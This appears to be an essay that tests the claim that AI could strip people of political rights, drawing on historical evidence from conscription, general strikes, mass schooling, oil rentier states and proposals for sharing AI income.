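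The statistical result on women's suffrage is inconclusive. Ingesson and colleagues used it to check their result for men. Few countries conscripted women, so a link between conscription and women's suffrage would have suggested that something else explained the result for men. They counted only reforms that gave the vote to women alone, which excludes joint reforms such as the British Act.

The United States is a clearer example of leverage. Ticchi and Vindigni report that American suffragists threatened to reduce their war work if they did not get the vote, and President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate in 1918 that women's suffrage was essential to winning the war. The constitutional amendment followed in 1920.

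### Pensions and taxes on the rich

Governments could also repay soldiers with money. Ingesson and colleagues cite the pensions for American Civil War veterans and their families, which were the country's first large public pension system, and the G.I. Bill after the Second World War. These benefits went to people who had served, so an exchange for service explains them better than a general growth of democracy does.

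Herbert Obinger and Klaus Petersen's 2017 article on mass warfare and the welfare state separates the effects of preparing for war, fighting it and dealing with its aftermath. A state's need for people changes between these stages. Before a war, a government may pay for health care because it wants fit recruits. Afterwards, it needs fewer soldiers but has widows and disabled veterans to support. Welfare spending can therefore rise after a war even though soldiers have lost much of their bargaining power.

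Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage make a related argument in their 2016 book on taxing the rich. They argue that the steep taxes of the two world wars were compensation, because if the state conscripted the labour of the poor, fairness required it to take more of the wealth of the rich, some of whom were profiting from the war. In their view, this case for taxing the rich lost force once countries stopped fighting mass wars.

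The American record fits Scheve and Stasavage's argument. The top income tax rate reached 94% in 1944 and was still 70% when the draft ended in 1973, but had fallen to 28% by 1988. Slow growth in the 1970s, fear that capital would move abroad and a change in economic ideas could also explain the fall. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, taxes on the rich were a gain that depended on the mass army and shrank along with it.

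### Voting rights after the mass army

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) argues that mass armies depended on the state of transport and weapons technology. Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies by wagon or live off the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would otherwise have run out of food, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways removed this limit, and France first used them on a large scale in war in 1859. From the late twentieth century, guided weapons let states destroy targets from far away with fewer soldiers.

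Onorato and colleagues collected data on 13 great powers at war between 1600 and 2000. After 1859, the share of the population in the armed forces was on average about two percentage points higher, more than double the earlier level. After 1970 it fell by about the same amount. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, although many scholars date the mass army from then. The evidence is stronger for railways than for precision weapons, because few great powers fought wars after 1970 and they acquired cruise missiles in the same period as other new weapons, so the data cannot isolate the effect of any one weapon.

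The vote did not become less secure in Britain or the United States after conscription ended, as it should have if the need for soldiers had been keeping it in place. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. The United States made the same change in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. In this case military service helped 18-year-olds win the vote, and they have kept it for more than fifty years since the draft ended in 1973.

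In an earlier American case, the gains did not last. Republicans argued after the Civil War that black men had earned the vote as soldiers, and the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in 1869, barred states from denying it to them because of race. From about 1890, southern states took the vote away from most of them in practice, through poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries. The army no longer needed them in large numbers, which fits the AI argument, but southern landowners still depended on their labour, and that did not protect their vote. Their position had changed because the federal government no longer enforced their rights. The Supreme Court struck down the white primary in 1944, during another mass war, and Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that the war influenced the judges.

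The decline of mass armies is the nearest past case of ordinary people ceasing to be essential in war, but it is an imperfect test of what AI might do. People whom armies no longer needed still worked and paid taxes, and they could still strike or riot. A government that took away the vote would still have needed human soldiers and police to enforce the decision. The change was also partial, because governments could expect to need conscripts again. The United States still requires young men to register for a possible draft, Sweden brought conscription back in 2017, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have relied on mobilized civilians.

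The record since 1970 is therefore evidence against the claim that people need to be useful as soldiers to keep the vote. It doesn't show whether they could keep it after losing every kind of leverage at once.

### Competition between states

Even a government that wants to protect its people's rights may come under pressure from abroad. In a 2024 paper that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, MacInnes and colleagues argue that military and economic competition favours states whose internal structure makes them stronger, because these states tend to conquer others, outlast them or attract imitators. On this view, broad rights spread partly because states that granted them could field larger and more willing armies, and a change in technology could favour a different kind of state.

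Selection of this sort has happened before. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over rival forms of organization in Europe because they standardized weights and measures, rationalized their economies and could wage war more effectively. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two centuries countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, because leaders feared attack or coercion. A government that prefers human soldiers might therefore still automate its army because its rivals were doing so.

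This mechanism is slower and less certain than a bargain between a ruler and his soldiers. Conquest has been rare since 1945, so a badly adapted state can survive long. Competition also does not always favour the same structure. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* finds that it produces decentralized empires in some conditions and centralized states in others.

One advantage democracies may have had in war is better soldiers. Ticchi and Vindigni cite 2002 work by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who found that soldiers from democracies showed better leadership and more initiative in battle. Automated weapons would make soldiers' quality matter less, though a democracy might still be better at designing or paying for the weapons.

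## Workers, taxpayers and states that live on oil

Workers can stop mines, railways and factories by striking, which gives them leverage over employers and governments. A strike costs both of them money even if nobody tries to overthrow the government, although a government facing a general strike may also fear a revolt. AI that could do the strikers' jobs would end the economic pressure, so the argument that AI could disempower people is much stronger if strikes won people the vote.

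### Strikes for the vote

Before 1893, only men who paid enough direct tax could vote for Belgium's parliament. About 137,000 men qualified, in a country of six million. When parliament rejected universal male suffrage that April, the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. About 200,000 people stopped work, including coal miners in the south, textile workers in Ghent and dockers in Antwerp. Soldiers and civic guards fired on crowds and killed several people. Within a week, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote.

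Belgium's 1893 voting reform expanded the electorate tenfold, to about 1.37 million, but gave some voters extra votes. Heads of household over 35 who paid a small tax got a second vote, as did men with some property, and educated men could have three. The 38% of voters with extra votes cast 60% of the ballots. Women still could not vote. At the next election, the governing Catholic party won 104 of the 152 seats and the socialists won 28.

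A week without coal was expensive, but parliament had also seen crowds and shootings, so the 1893 strike does not show which of the two moved it. Two later strikes help answer that question. In 1902 about 300,000 Belgians struck for equal votes, troops again killed demonstrators, and the party called off the strike having gained nothing. In 1913 about 400,000 people joined a peaceful strike that the party had spent months preparing, and they won only a committee to study the question. Men got equal votes in 1919, after a world war and amid fear of unrest. If lost production had been decisive, the 1913 strike should have achieved the most, because it was the largest and relied the least on disorder.

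Finnish workers won more with their general strike of 1905, which led to voting rights for all men and women the next year. But Finland belonged to the Russian Empire, and the tsar had just lost a war with Japan and faced revolution at home. Strikes seem to have worked best against governments that were already in trouble.

Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens give organized workers a larger role in their 1992 book *Capitalist Development and Democracy*, which compares Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. They argue that industry brought workers together in towns and factories, where they could form unions and parties, and that it weakened landlords who depended on cheap, tightly controlled labour. Workers were the most consistent supporters of full democracy, but they were rarely strong enough to win it without allies. The middle classes often wanted the vote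 for themselves and then lost interest. Ruth Berins Collier's 1999 comparison of European and South American cases gives workers a smaller part in many of the early reforms.

This theory helps explain why so few people could vote during the thousands of years when societies depended on farm labour. Peasants were scattered, which made it harder for them to organize than it was for factory workers.

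Carles Boix puts more weight on what workers earn. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), he argues that the rich accept democracy when they expect its taxes to cost them less than repression would. Suppose owners are 10% of the population and receive half of all income, and voters would impose a 30% tax and share the proceeds equally. Owners would pay 15% of national income and get 3% back, a net loss of 12%. If skilled workers earned more and the owners' share were only a quarter, the same tax would cost owners a net 4.5%. If repression cost them 8% of national income, they would repress in the first case and accept democracy in the second. Boix adds that owners have less to fear from voters if they can move their wealth abroad.

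In Boix's theory, skilled workers help democracy by lowering what it costs the rich in taxes, even if those workers can't organize a strike. AI could reverse this by cutting wages and raising the owners' share of income. The evidence for the theory is disputed. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued in 2014 that democracy tends to follow rising income inequality, because newly rich groups want protection from a state that could seize their property.

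### Useful people without rights

Cotton accounted for more than half of American exports in the decades before the Civil War, and enslaved people grew most of it. Because planters depended so heavily on this labour, they had a reason to fund slave patrols, demand laws for the return of runaways and, in several states, make it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. In this case, employers' need for labour led to less schooling and fewer rights.

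The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour can cause serfdom, since landowners who would otherwise have to compete for workers gain more by tying them to the land. After the Black Death, many peasants in western Europe won higher wages and more freedom, but lords in parts of eastern Europe later tightened their control over peasants.

Coercion also survived in industrial Britain. Until 1875, employers could prosecute workers for leaving before their contracts ended, and courts could imprison them. In a 2013 study, Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers brought more prosecutions when demand for labour was high. Parliament abolished these penalties eight years after the second Reform Act gave many urban workers the vote. In the AI argument, bargaining power leads to political rights, but at least in this case, political rights seem to have increased workers' bargaining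 power.

Workers have leverage only if they can refuse to work and survive the consequences. When people are forced to work, refusal easily turns into revolt. At Christmas 1831, enslaved Jamaicans led by Samuel Sharpe stopped work and demanded wages. The strike became a rebellion, and the colonial authorities killed hundreds of people. The British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833, partly because it feared another uprising.

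### What governments wanted from schools

Kulveit and colleagues attribute both mass schooling and the spread of political rights to the state's need for its citizens. They cite two articles for this claim, but neither supports it well.

Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* that governments frightened by violence expanded primary schools to teach obedience. Frederick II of Prussia wanted teachers to educate rural children "far enough that they neither steal nor murder", but not so far that they would leave for the cities. He approved plans for rural schooling in 1754, after peasant rebellions and before the Seven Years War. England led the Industrial Revolution but lagged behind much of Europe in primary schooling, the opposite of what we would expect if factories' need for skilled workers had driven the expansion of schools. In Europe and Latin America, most children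 attended primary school before their countries became democracies.

Paglayan tested the theory with enrolment data for 40 countries from 1828 to 2015. She estimates that a civil war raised primary enrolment by 11.2 percentage points in the long run, from about 20% before the war. She also studied Chile, where the government expanded schooling after the civil war of 1859 and concentrated on provinces that had rebelled. She finds that the aim was to teach respect for authority, not to buy off the rebels. Plans for industry or a richer treasury don't explain the pattern either.

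These findings support the idea that states respond to the threat of revolt, and count against the idea that states provided early mass schooling because people were useful as workers. A ruler wants obedience from people who produce nothing as much as from people who produce a lot, so pointing out that a state also depends on its people's obedience does little to defend Kulveit and colleagues. A ruler who wants obedience might keep schools open after AI had taken the jobs, but the children would not necessarily benefit.

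The evidence does not rule out that demand for skills drove the expansion of schooling in other times and places. Paglayan accepts that this explanation fits the Soviet Union in the 1930s and East Asia in the 1950s, which gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' examples of South Korea and Taiwan. She also cites evidence that wars between countries led to school reforms. Secondary schooling may fit the skills explanation even better. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 9% in 1910 to about half in 1940, when offices and factories paid well for what they had learned. But most American adults could vote, and local voters paid for many of the schools.

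The second article, *Violent conflicts and state capacity* (Babajide, Ahmad and Coleman, 2021), is even less relevant to the claim, because its results don't concern why governments build schools or let people vote. It studied 49 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 2000 to 2015 and found that conflict reduced state capacity as measured by tax revenue but increased it as measured by military spending.

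### Oil and democracy

Rentier states offer the most direct evidence of what happens when a government can do without its people's taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first careful statistical test across many countries. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy. His basic equation predicts a country's score from conditions five years earlier:

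$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Regime}_t = a &+ b_1\text{Oil}_{t-5}+b_2\text{Minerals}_{t-5}+b_3\log(\text{Income}_{t-5})\\
&+b_4\text{Islam}+b_5\text{OECD}+b_6\text{Regime}_{t-5}+\text{year effects}
\end{aligned}
$$

Oil and Minerals are fuel and other mineral exports as percentages of GDP, Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD marks the rich industrial countries. Ross estimated $b_1$ at about −0.035. A country with fuel exports at 45% of GDP, roughly the level of Nigeria or Kuwait in the 1990s, would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Food and other farm exports did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to them.

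Ross tested three ways oil might hold back democracy. Governments with oil money might tax people less and so face fewer demands, spend more on patronage, or pay for larger security forces. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he allowed two or three years between them. His tax measure includes taxes on company profits, so it cannot be used to distinguish states that need workers from states that need profitable firms.

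Countries with oil may differ from other countries in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this by using data going back to 1800 to test whether individual countries became less democratic as their resource income rose. They found no tendency for this to happen, and judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had either benefited politically or been unaffected. Ross had already reported in a footnote that oil lost its statistical significance in his own analysis when he looked only at changes within countries.

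Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data and model but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found little sign of harm before then and a strong effect afterwards, even when they compared each country with itself over time.

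Simple counts show the same break. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 states one by one, without a comparison group. Many oil states became more democratic, but states without oil went further. The political scientist Ranjit Lall reanalysed the data with a better treatment of missing values, and the results supported Andersen and Ross.

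Their account is more convincing because it explains both sets of findings. Still, democracy spread through Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa in the same years, and largely missed the Middle East. Six of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross count as steady producers since 1960 lie around the Persian Gulf. If something other than oil held that region back, its effect could show up in the statistics as an effect of oil. In Ross's earlier study, controlling for the Arabian Peninsula cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60%. Latin America does not fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich dictatorships were more likely than others to become democracies. Dunning's explanation is that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from elections.

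### Norway and Kuwait

Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships become democracies, so their results concern how people win political rights. AI would mostly affect people who already have those rights. The usual example of that situation is Norway, which kept its democracy after finding oil. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. When companies found the first large oil field in 1969, voters, courts and a capable civil service could already control the income. Norway now saves most of that income in a public fund and spends a small part each year.

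Before oil, Kuwait's rulers relied on local merchants for customs revenue and loans, which gave the merchants some say in government. Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Kuwaitis later got an elected parliament, but the emir suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Citizens receive generous benefits and pay no income tax, so a state that doesn't need its people's money may still look after them. Foreigners, who make up about two-thirds of the population and do most of the private-sector work, cannot vote.

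The comparison suggests that institutions matter more than the source of revenue, at least where they are old and strong. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Norway still depends on its people, who pay high taxes and do most of the country's work. Venezuela is a less reassuring example. It became a democracy in 1958 and nationalized its oil in 1976, and its elected governments survived for decades before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled the limits on their power.

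### How far AI resembles oil

One objection to the comparison with oil is that oil sits in the ground under one government's control, while AI companies compete with each other and can move. Competition should pass much of the benefit to customers through lower prices, and a government that taxed too heavily could lose the industry. The history of oil partly supports this objection, since Andersen and Ross found little harm to democracy from oil in the period when private companies kept the profits.

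The oil companies in these states were mostly foreign, and the countries around them still ran on human labour. The owners of AI companies, by contrast, could be a powerful group in domestic politics. Competition might reduce their profits without creating any new need for workers, because the income could go to the owners of chips, land and power stations instead. A government that depended on a few such owners would have a reason to listen to them but no similar reason to listen to everyone else.

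Taxation also probably matters little to representation. In 2012 the American presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained that 47% of Americans paid no income tax, but those people could still vote. Pensioners often receive more from the state than they pay, and politicians court them. Ross quotes John Waterbury's view that heavy taxation in the Middle East has caused revolts but no pressure for democracy. The effect of taxes in Ross's data is short-lived, which also suggests a weak link between taxation and representation.

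The rentier argument can withstand part of this objection because it concerns what a government needs from the population as a whole. A state funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep employment, schools and courts working well, including for people who pay little tax. But the objection does show that nobody should treat tax payments as the main protection for the vote.

### Sharing the income from AI

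Governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this would give the state power over people, because it could stop the payments.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. The dividend survived, and candidates have fought elections over its size. Residents' votes protected the dividend to some extent without guaranteeing its amount.

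Payments might not keep people content either. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. Among people who valued work for its purpose, company or status, those who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were especially likely to think the political system was rigged. A basic income could therefore leave in place some of the discontent that makes revolt a threat.

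In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose giving each citizen a unique key to a share of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the share or lease it to others. Citizens could therefore withhold their computing power, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to workers' power to withhold their labour.

The proposal addresses the right problem, since it aims to restore bargaining power as well as income. It would work only if the keyed chips did a large share of the work and nobody could quickly replace them. Citizens would also have to act together, because one person's refusal would have as little effect as one miner striking alone, and people short of money might lease their shares for years ahead. Most importantly, the state would have to be unable to override the keys or force people to use them. Striking miners were less exposed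 to this risk, because a government that seized their tools would still have needed miners to use them.
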